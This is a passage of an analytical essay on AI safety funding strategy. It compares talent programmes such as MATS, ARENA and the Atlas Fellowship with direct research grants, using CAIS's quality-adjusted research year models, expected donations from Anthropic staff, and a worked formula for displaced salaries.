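| 2038 | 11 | 8 |
| 2028 or 2038, equally likely | 6 | 4 |

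The recruit with the four-year delay does better when the cut-off date is uncertain, because an early cut-off can't reduce her useful years below zero. All the value of recruiting her comes from the chance that the cut-off falls after her delay ends.

Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, argues that people should plan for a wide range of dates for AI's arrival, and that slow projects such as field-building, foundational research and new organisations can have more leverage if AI comes late. But by then, regulation, the job market and the leading companies may all have changed. A fellowship that teaches students how legislation gets passed would probably still be useful for policy work in 2036, unlike one that teaches the details of this year's AI bills.

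Ord also treats the field's work as a portfolio, so one donor doesn't need to cover every date if others cover the rest. If most funders are preparing for 2028, another donor can do more good by funding slow projects. If most are funding slow projects, preparing for 2028 does more good. But Ord told Wiblin that broad uncertainty doesn't justify choosing whichever date suits a donor's favourite programme.

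### Money from Anthropic's staff

Somebody still has to employ recruits once they are ready. Many people in the field expect large donations from employees of AI companies, especially Anthropic, which gives donors another reason to fund talent programmes now.

*Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) illustrates the reasoning with an example. In it, other donors will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and one donor has $200,000 to give. If that donor had planned to split the money evenly between the two years, giving the second $100,000 this year instead would raise this year's funding by 9 per cent and cut next year's by only 1 per cent. If returns are logarithmic, that $100,000 does nearly nine times as much good this year as next year. If output rises with the square root of funding, it does about three times as much. The argument isn't only about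 AI, as the paper's author runs a project to detect new pandemics early.

This is a reason to give early, whatever the donor funds. The case for talent programmes also depends on the claim that organisations take time to grow and may not be able to use the new money when it comes. The blogger thought donations that prepare them for it were especially valuable. One of Bergal's readers made the same point about AI safety, arguing that once there is plenty of money, the field will be short of good people and projects to spend it on, and that talent programmes produce both but take time.

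Suppose a field has 1,000 people ready to work and enough money to employ them all, and a talent programme adds 50 more. If new donors then pay for 200 extra posts, all 50 can work, and the donor who funded the programme doesn't have to pay their salaries. If the money never comes, the 50 can only compete for the existing posts. A donor who thinks the money has a 40 per cent chance of coming should expect about 20 extra workers on average.

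In practice these would need to be people who could lead teams or start organisations, since supervisors are already scarcer than beginners.

### How much will come, and when

In December 2025, a prediction market put the median date for Anthropic's IPO at June 2027, and people were talking about a valuation of $300 billion. The company went public in November 2026 at five times that valuation. This removes the blogger's worry that the IPO might take a long time. The blogger also worried that Anthropic might fail and that its staff might want to fund different things.

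*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that Anthropic staff have pledged shares worth about $23 billion. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer employees, which would add roughly $53 billion. Both figures assume a share price of $95. At the closing price of $87.64 on 23 November, the pledges and matches together would be worth about $70 billion. Anthropic has also put shares worth about $74 billion into a fund for public benefit, but hasn't said when it will give them away.

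The table shows what $70 billion would mean for existential risk under different assumptions about how much of the money goes to that cause and how quickly donors spend it.

| Share going to existential risk | If spent over 3 years | If spent over 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $230 million a year | $70 million a year |
| 5% | $1.2 billion a year | $350 million a year |
| 20% | $4.7 billion a year | $1.4 billion a year |

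Good Ventures planned about $1 billion of AI grants for 2026, so the new money might add 7 per cent to that or multiply it by more than five. The founders' pledges could add much more, but Anthropic calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its filing, and the founders may have to wait up to a year before selling most of their shares.

Employees will also need time to turn their shares into grants. They could sell 10 per cent on the first day and can sell another 35 per cent after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that they have to schedule sales in advance, and many must wait 60 days between making a plan and selling. Some will give shares to donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that let donors decide later which charities get the money. As Canelakes points out, the law doesn't require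 these funds to pay out anything in a given year.

Observers disagree about how quickly the staff will give. Adam Nash, whose company Daffy runs donor-advised funds for them, told the Associated Press that he expects this younger generation to give faster than earlier donors. The historian Benjamin Soskis also expects urgency, because people who have made money from AI see extreme danger in it as well as promise. But he says few technology executives have managed to give away their fortunes. Kumar Garg, who matches donors with scientific projects, warned that spending philanthropic money well is hard.

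There is little evidence so far about which causes the staff will choose. Anthropic itself has given $40 million to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, but it has also committed $50 million to charities around San Francisco and $200 million to work on AI's effects on employment. The company's choices may be a poor guide to those of its employees.

When funding arrives late, recruits also have to wait for jobs. With a cut-off three years away, a graduate who is ready after one year but can't find a paid post until the end of the second has one useful year instead of two. If the funding never arrives, the field may have trained people it can't employ, as happened when FTX collapsed.

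### Direct projects that can't wait

The same forecast of new money can also be a reason to fund direct work now. Researchers who finish training in 2029 can't help with an AI safety law that a government plans to vote on in 2027. If the cut-off comes in 2028, most of the new donors may arrive too late, and only today's donors can pay for the work in time.

Some direct projects may also remain short of money after the new donors arrive. People whose wealth consists of Anthropic shares may not want to fund a campaign to stop the development of more powerful AI, and an organisation that audits Anthropic may not want their money. Lobbying may stay underfunded too, because in the United States a group that lobbies free of the limits on ordinary charities can't offer its donors a tax deduction, which puts many of them off. A donor who funds such projects might make a difference that lasts for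 years, whereas funding a project that Anthropic's staff would have funded in 2028 anyway only starts it a year or two sooner.

That gain can still be large for a new organisation, because big donors find it easier to expand a group with a track record than to start a new one. Suppose a donor pays for two experienced researchers to start a laboratory in 2027. They can begin direct work in the first month, and by 2029 they may be able to hire and supervise ten more people if funding for their salaries has arrived. If it hasn't, the donor has still bought two years of research. A training programme whose graduates can't find posts would produce much less.

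## Comparing two grants with numbers

A donor comparing a salary with a fellowship needs a unit that covers both. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, used one in models it published in July 2023 to compare talent programmes with paying researchers directly. The models describe programmes as they were several years ago, including one that CAIS had already closed. But they set out each step between a grant and the research it leads to, so a reader can see which steps the answer depends on.

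### The quality-adjusted research year

The unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* defines it as a year of work, at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, done now by a research scientist of average ability for the machine-learning community who is at her peak productivity. Her topic is as relevant to AI safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them.

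Other research counts for more or less. CAIS valued a professor's year at ten times a scientist's, and a year from an engineer or PhD student at a tenth. It gave research on trojans (hidden behaviour that someone has planted in an AI model) ten times the weight of adversarial robustness, and it gave some topics no weight at all. A participant's expected total is:

QARYs = job weight × ability × the sum over 60 years of (time spent on research × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)

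The benefit of a programme is this total with the programme minus the total without it. CAIS illustrated this with an imaginary programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2 per cent chance of becoming a research scientist, and would then work for 58 years. The programme leads them to choose adversarial robustness instead of topics with no relevance to safety. Each student adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the ten add 11.6, or 58 QARYs per million dollars.

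That simple version ignores when the research is done. In the full models, research loses 20 per cent of its value for each year of delay, so a year of research now is worth about six years of research done eight years from now. CAIS argued that young research topics often grow exponentially, which gives early contributors unusual influence. If interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, had started a year earlier, it could plausibly have 20 per cent more researchers. CAIS thought even a 30 per cent annual discount was plausible. In 2014, Ord guessed nearly the opposite, that research on specific risks would be worth more later, and CAIS accepted that others might prefer to wait until there are more advanced AI systems to study.

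### What the models found

The table gives the main results. The figures for the prize, the workshop and the social event come from a companion piece, *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023). Atlas was a ten-day programme with a scholarship for secondary-school students. NeurIPS is a leading machine-learning conference.

| Grant | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
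|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| NeurIPS social event | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| **Direct: PhD student for five years** | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
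| **Direct: research scientist for one year** | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

The two direct grants differ by a factor of five. The talent programmes differ by a factor of about 700 between Atlas and the workshop, or about 6,000 if the social event is included. Paying the scientist ranks above three of the seven programmes and below the other four. On these figures, a donor who knows only that a grant removes talent barriers knows very little about whether it is better than direct work. Some of the spread is probably error, since multiplying several guesses tends to produce extreme results.

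Much of the rest comes from the cost per participant. The models' figures imply costs of about $80,000 for Atlas, $6,000 for the summer course, $2,000 for the student group and the stipends, and $200 for the workshop. CAIS added the other factors for the student programmes in stages, and the next table shows QARYs per million dollars after each stage.

| Factors included so far | Atlas | Summer course | Student group | Stipends |
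|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 15 | 190 | 520 | 560 |
| Chance of a research career, and type of job | 39 | 270 | 470 | 2,600 |
| Ability and relevance | 340 | 1,000 | 2,800 | 18,000 |
| Productivity, leaving AI, and time | 4.7 | 19 | 140 | 340 |

The last stage divides the estimates for the stipends and the summer course by about 50, and the estimate for Atlas by about 70 because its participants are the youngest. It divides the student group's estimate by only 20, since some members are PhD students who will be doing research soon. The group ranks first of the four with a very high discount rate and ties for last with a very low one.

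Atlas's score calls for more caution than the others. CAIS asked its organisers about the assumptions, but they were too busy to help, so CAIS leaned towards optimistic assumptions where it was unsure. It also counted only technical AI safety research, though Atlas had broader aims. A policy fellowship would score close to zero on this measure, however good it was.

### Testing the inputs

CAIS called the inputs first-pass guesses. It wrote that most came second-hand "following a short moment of thought", and that the inputs were then adjusted to make them consistent.

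Some readers couldn't see how one scientist could produce 84 QARYs in a year. According to the comments, CAIS assumed she was ten times as able as the average machine-learning researcher and worked on trojans, which also count tenfold. Multiplying the two gives 100, and small deductions for time and productivity reduce that to 84. The PhD student gets the same two multipliers but counts as only a tenth of a scientist, and midway through the degree she is about half as productive as at her peak.

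One reader then searched the published code for the tenfold ability and found only ability settings of one. Wherever the factor of ten entered the calculation, replacing it with average ability would cut the scientist's yield from 170 QARYs per million dollars to 17. The student group, which came slightly behind her, would then be eight times as cost-effective as she is. Some advantage for the scientist is reasonable, because a donor who picks one researcher can be more selective than a course that admits fifty students. But CAIS gave most student participants an ability of about one, so the comparison is between an exceptional hire and ordinary recruits.

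CAIS also assumed that without the grant she would have worked on something irrelevant to safety. If there was a 50% chance that she would have done equally useful safety research anyway, the 170 estimated for her falls to 85.

The social event's score is the hardest to believe. CAIS counted anyone who stayed for more than five minutes as an attendee. Its figures imply about 300 attendees, who together produce 150 extra QARYs, or half a year of research each. The model produces this result because many attendees already have research jobs, a professor counts as ten scientists, and a very slight shift in someone's choice of topics can last for decades.

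CAIS estimated that shift rather than measuring it. For each programme, it asked people who had run such events what participants probably worked on before and after. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* concedes that this is not a robust way to estimate such an important number, and recommends comparing participants' research records before and after the programme with those of a control group. For the student programmes, CAIS found that switching between two plausible views about which topics matter could change the final result a thousandfold.

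The models are also inconsistent about pay. The scientist's $500,000 includes her salary, but the cost of a student programme excludes what employers later pay its graduates. In the imaginary programme for ten undergraduates, the 11.6 years of research would cost $5.8 million at the same $500,000 a year, which is 29 times the programme's budget. Including that cost would reduce the result from 58 QARYs per million dollars to about 2.

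It isn't obvious that a donor should add the cost of salaries. CAIS assumed that these students would otherwise have researched irrelevant topics, so a university might have paid them the same salaries without the programme. The professors at the workshop also already had jobs. But if a graduate takes a post at an AI safety charity, the charity has to pay the salary, and might otherwise have used the money to hire someone else.

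Later public estimates don't settle the matter. In 2026 Coefficient Giving awarded about $13 million to 28 organisations that help people move into high-impact careers, and estimated that each dollar would create about $5,500 of social benefit on average. It called these estimates early and uncertain. The grants cover many causes, and the specialised ones most often focus on global health, so the figure can't be converted into QARYs for AI safety. Coefficient Giving judged the most common kinds of grant, career advice and fellowships in several countries, by how many high-impact career changes they could produce for their budgets. That is close to what a donor needs, but a count of career changes doesn't include who pays for the new careers.

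### A worked comparison

The following example includes the missing salaries, and all its figures are invented. The training course is shorter and cheaper than the fellowship in the donor's original example, and a researcher costs more.

A donor has $1 million. A fully productive researcher costs $250,000 a year with overheads, so a direct grant buys four researcher-years.

The same money trains 40 people at $25,000 each. The steps from there to research are:

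1. The course changes the plans of 10 per cent of them, so four people try to enter the field who otherwise would not have.
2. Half of the four find posts, which leaves two.
3. Each of the two works for five years, making ten paid years.
4. They are 0.7 times as productive as the researchers whom the direct grant would pay, so the ten years are worth seven.

On this count the course comes out ahead, seven years to four, so its multiplier is 7 ÷ 4 = 1.75. But employing the two recruits for ten years costs their employers $2.5 million.

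Suppose first that the employers would otherwise have spent that $2.5 million on fully productive researchers. The field gains seven years of research and loses ten, so the course leaves it three years worse off than if the donor had given nothing. Training and employing the recruits costs $3.5 million in total, which would have paid for 14 years of research instead of seven if spent on direct hiring.

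If the $2.5 million would otherwise have gone unspent, the field loses nothing by spending it on the recruits, and the course still leads seven to four. In most real cases, only part of the recruits' pay would otherwise have funded other research. That part is the displaced share.

| Displaced share of recruits' pay | Research lost | Net effect of the course | Net effect of the direct grant |
|---|---|---|---|
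| 0% | 0 years | +7 years | +4 years |
| 30% | 3 years | +4 years | +4 years |
| 50% | 5 years | +2 years | +4 years |
| 70% | 7 years | 0 | +4 years |
| 100% | 10 years | −3 years | +4 years |

The break-even point is 30 per cent. Above 70 per cent, each recruit causes the field to lose more research than he produces, so a bigger course makes things worse.

If money is the constraint, a new recruit helps only by being better than whoever would otherwise have had the job. This may seem to undervalue the course, since a field can normally use more people even when it has to pay them. If all of the recruits' pay would otherwise have gone to other people in the field, the recruits would have to be 1.4 times as productive as the people they replace for the course to match the direct grant.

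A general formula makes it easier to try other figures. Let *c* be the cost of a training place and *s* the yearly cost of a researcher. Let *e* be the share of trainees who try to enter the field only because of the course, *j* the share of those who find posts, *y* the years they stay, *q* their productivity and *d* the displaced share. The course beats the direct grant if:

*e* × *j* × *y* × (*q* − *d*) > *c* ÷ *s*

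The left side is the net years of research that each place produces, and the right side is the years of research that the price of a place would have bought. In the example, *c* ÷ *s* is 0.1 and *e* × *j* × *y* is 0.25, so *q* − *d* must exceed 0.4. If *q* is 0.7, *d* must be below 0.3.

The formula assumes that the direct grant buys four years of research. This is fair if the donor already knows of a good researcher without funding. But if the recruits' pay would have gone unspent because employers couldn't find anyone good enough, the donor's own $1 million might have gone unspent for the same reason. Suppose the displaced share applies to both, so that half of all research money pays for fully productive researchers and the other half goes unspent. The direct grant is then worth two years instead of four, which equals the course's net gain, and the break-even point rises from 30 to 50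 per cent.

A donor should therefore not combine the best case for each side, because the two depend on different conditions. If money is plentiful and researchers are scarce, the course does well and the direct grant may do badly. The reverse is true if money is short.

### Inputs that reverse the answer

The next table shows the value each input would need, with the others unchanged, for the course to match the direct grant. The direct grant again buys fully productive researchers.

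| Input | In the example | If no pay is displaced | If half is displaced | If all is displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees whose plans change | 10% | 5.7% | 20% | Impossible |
| Of those, share who find posts | 50% | 29% | 100% | Impossible |
| Years in the field | 5 | 2.9 | 10 | Impossible |
| Productivity | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Cost of a place, at most | $25,000 | $43,750 | $12,500 | Impossible |
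| Yearly cost of a researcher, at least | $250,000 | $143,000 | $500,000 | Impossible |

Changing any of the six inputs can reverse the answer. Even with no pay displaced, halving one of the first four inputs or doubling the cost of a place makes the direct grant better. Productivity matters in a different way from the other inputs, as the last column shows. When all the pay is displaced, recruits who are less productive than the people they replace do harm, and adding more recruits can't make up for it.

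The share of trainees whose plans change is probably the least certain input, except perhaps for the displaced share. The earlier range for BlueDot's courses was 1 to 30 per cent, but it applied to alumni who already had jobs, so it is only a rough guide to all trainees. At 1 per cent, the course in the example produces 0.7 years of research before accounting for displacement, and at 30 per cent it produces 21.

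Small errors also compound. A donor could easily be wrong by a fifth about each of four factors: the effect, the share who find posts, the years and the productivity. If all four are a fifth lower than the example assumes, the estimate falls from seven years to 2.9 and the direct grant does more. If all four are a fifth higher, the estimate rises to 14.5 years.

Timing can also reverse the answer. If the recruits start work after a year and research loses 20 per cent of its value annually, as CAIS assumed, each recruit's five years of work are worth only about 2.7. The course then produces 3.8 years instead of seven, and the direct grant narrowly wins even with no pay displaced. The course stays ahead if the discount is below about 18 per cent, so donors could choose differently depending on whether they accept CAIS's reasoning or find it slightly exaggerated.

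(The formula leaves out harm from recruits who end up making AI more powerful. It also needs the course's counterfactual effect, given what other programmes are doing, and a share of the credit for each career won't serve.)

### What places and researchers really cost

Two published prices for direct work differ fivefold. CAIS's scientist cost $500,000 a year. In late 2024, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) estimated that $1 million pays for about ten person-years at typical stipends of $100,000. At the LTFF's price, the direct grant in the example buys ten years of research, which is more than the course's seven even if no pay is displaced. At CAIS's price, the grant buys only two years, and the course yields more unless more than half of the pay is displaced.

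The two prices presumably buy different things. A stipend supports someone working alone, often early in a career, while $500,000 might cover an experienced scientist with computing and an office. If the person on the stipend is half as productive as the scientist, $1 million buys the equivalent of five years of the scientist's work, not ten. A donor who compares cheap researchers with an expensive fellowship without adjusting for this will overestimate the value of direct work.

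Among training programs, MATS and ARENA have the best-documented costs. ARENA is a five-week course in London that teaches the engineering skills AI safety research requires. It received about $1.04 million in 2025, according to Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025). The previous year's grant was about $318,000, according to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024). ARENA 5.0, 6.0 and 7.0 had 28, 27 and 29 participants respectively. If the 2025 grant covered all three courses and nothing else, a place cost about $12,000. The cost is this low partly because ARENA gives no stipend, though it pays for travel and accommodation.

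MATS costs more. Kidd, in *MATS is fundraising for Summer 2025 and could support more scholars*, put the marginal cost of a place at $35,000. The average cost seems to have been higher. Open Philanthropy gave $2.64 million through one partner organisation and $733,000 through a second for the winter 2023–24 programme, which supported 63 people. If both sums went entirely to that programme, the average was about $54,000 per person.

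These grants may not have covered all the costs. Open Philanthropy (2024) recommended $3.38 million for the fellowship in June 2024 and later made separate grants of $2.32 million for MATS's research expenses. A donor who divided only the main grant by the number of fellows would underestimate the cost per fellow.

MATS has also increased its funding per place. For summer 2026 it offered a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget, or $27,000 before housing, meals, travel and staff. For the 12 weeks beginning in January 2027, MATS (2026) offers $6,400 a month and up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects. A fellow who uses the whole budget would cost about $62,000 before those other expenses. Kidd's $35,000 is probably too low for a technical place now.

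The table puts these prices into the formula, keeping the example's $250,000 researcher, five-year stay and productivity of 0.7. It shows what share of participants must find jobs only because of the programme for the programme to match the direct grant. In the example this share was 5 per cent.

| Programme | Cost per place | Share needed, no pay displaced | Share needed, half displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
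| ARENA, 2025 grant | about $12,000 | 1.4% | 5% |
| Illustrative course | $25,000 | 2.9% | 10% |
| MATS, extra place in 2025 | $35,000 | 4% | 14% |
| MATS, winter 2023–24 average | about $54,000 | 6% | 21% |
| MATS, technical place in 2027 | $62,000 plus housing and staff | over 7% | over 25% |

None of these shares looks hard to reach if no pay is displaced. If half of it is displaced, at least one in seven MATS fellows would have to be someone who would otherwise have stayed out of the field, and perhaps one in four at the 2027 price. This is possible, but we can't confirm it from MATS's alumni figures, because they include people like Hobbhahn who were already doing safety research.

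The table is a bit unfair to MATS. Its fellows do research during the programme, and 12 weeks at half of full productivity is worth about $29,000 at the example's price. Subtracting that from the 2027 cost leaves $33,000 plus housing and staff. Its fellows may also be better than the 0.7 assumed. If they were as good as the researchers a donor could otherwise fund, the shares for half displacement would fall by 60 per cent, so the place at $35,000 would need a share of only about 6 per cent.

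ARENA reports unusually useful evidence about its participants' jobs. Of the 26 people who finished the course in June 2026, six (23 per cent) had full-time AI safety jobs due to start within four months. ARENA says all six had their offers before the course began, so although 23 per cent is well above every bar in ARENA's row, it is not evidence of how many jobs the course caused. Eight of the 26 were already in AI safety work or fellowships when they arrived.

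Another six were being considered for jobs, two of them as a direct result of being at ARENA. The share is 8 per cent if those two get jobs they would never otherwise have found, and zero if they would have found similar jobs six months later, because ARENA would then only have saved them time.

ARENA does seem to save time. Participants guessed that learning the material alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks on average, compared with five on the course. Across 26 people, that saves about 2.3 years. At a productivity of 0.7, this is worth 1.6 years of research, while the course's cost of roughly $320,000 would have paid for 1.3 years of research directly. The course comes out slightly ahead, but this relies on the participants' own guesses and assumes that they spend all the saved time on research and that someone pays them for it. One participant said the main benefit was the structure and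 motivation to learn the material at all, which this calculation leaves out.

### Whose money pays the recruits

Nobody has published the displaced share for any of these programmes, though there are some clues. LTFF reports that AI companies fund a large fraction of technical safety work through their own safety teams. If a company creates a safety post for a recruit with money that would otherwise have paid for a product engineer, the safety field loses no money. But if the company has a fixed number of safety posts, the recruit takes one from another candidate, and the displaced share is high even though no charity has paid anything.

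The fund also reports that more than two-thirds of the fellows in a typical MATS cohort apply to it for money, many with competitive applications. Those who succeed receive money that the fund could have given to other researchers, so a donor who pays for more MATS places may also be adding to the number of people who apply to the fund.

A donor can estimate the displaced share in parts. Suppose a third of recruits' pay comes from companies and governments that would otherwise have spent it outside safety, and the rest comes from donors. If half of the donors' money would otherwise have bought equally expensive and fully productive research, the displaced share is ⅔ × ½, or 33 per cent, which is just past the break-even point in the example. If only a quarter would have, the share is 17 per cent and the course comes out ahead, by 5.3 years to four.

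The answer also depends on how much money is in the field. The large donations that people expect from Anthropic's staff would lower the displaced share if employers couldn't spend them all on good researchers. A course that does less good per dollar than direct work this year could then do more next year, even if its price and graduates stayed the same.

### What to ask a programme

Coefficient Giving found that applicants for its careers grants varied widely in how they tracked outcomes, and it is considering a project to set clearer standards. Until programmes share such standards, a donor will have to ask each one for the figures. These would be the most useful:

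- **The cost of the next places**, including staff, housing, computing and any research expenses that another grant covers.
- **What each participant was doing beforehand**, with the date of any job offer. ARENA's six jobs would have been very misleading without the dates.
- **What happened to the applicants who only just missed a place**, over the same period as the participants.
- **How many alumni are still doing direct work after one, three and five years.** Most surveys give a single snapshot, which can't show how long people stay.
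- **Employers' ratings of alumni against their other recent hires.** Alumni can't judge their own productivity reliably, and it is the only input that can rescue a programme when money is short.
- **Who pays the alumni**, and what the employer would have done with the post. Asking whether the runner-up was nearly as good would give a rough estimate of what the field lost.

A programme with 40 graduates a year could collect most of this, apart from the employers' answers, with a few days' work. The results will be noisy. If a course changes the plans of four of its 40 trainees and two of those find posts, it adds two people a year, and one more or one fewer would change the estimate by half. Several years of data, or several similar programmes reporting in the same way, would help much more than a longer questionnaire.

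The donor should ask the laboratory that wants the direct grant similar questions. The laboratory should name the people it would hire, or at least explain how it would find them, and say what those people would do without the grant. If two of its posts have been vacant for a year, another $1 million is unlikely to buy four researcher-years soon. The laboratory should also say whether another funder is likely to pay for the same posts.
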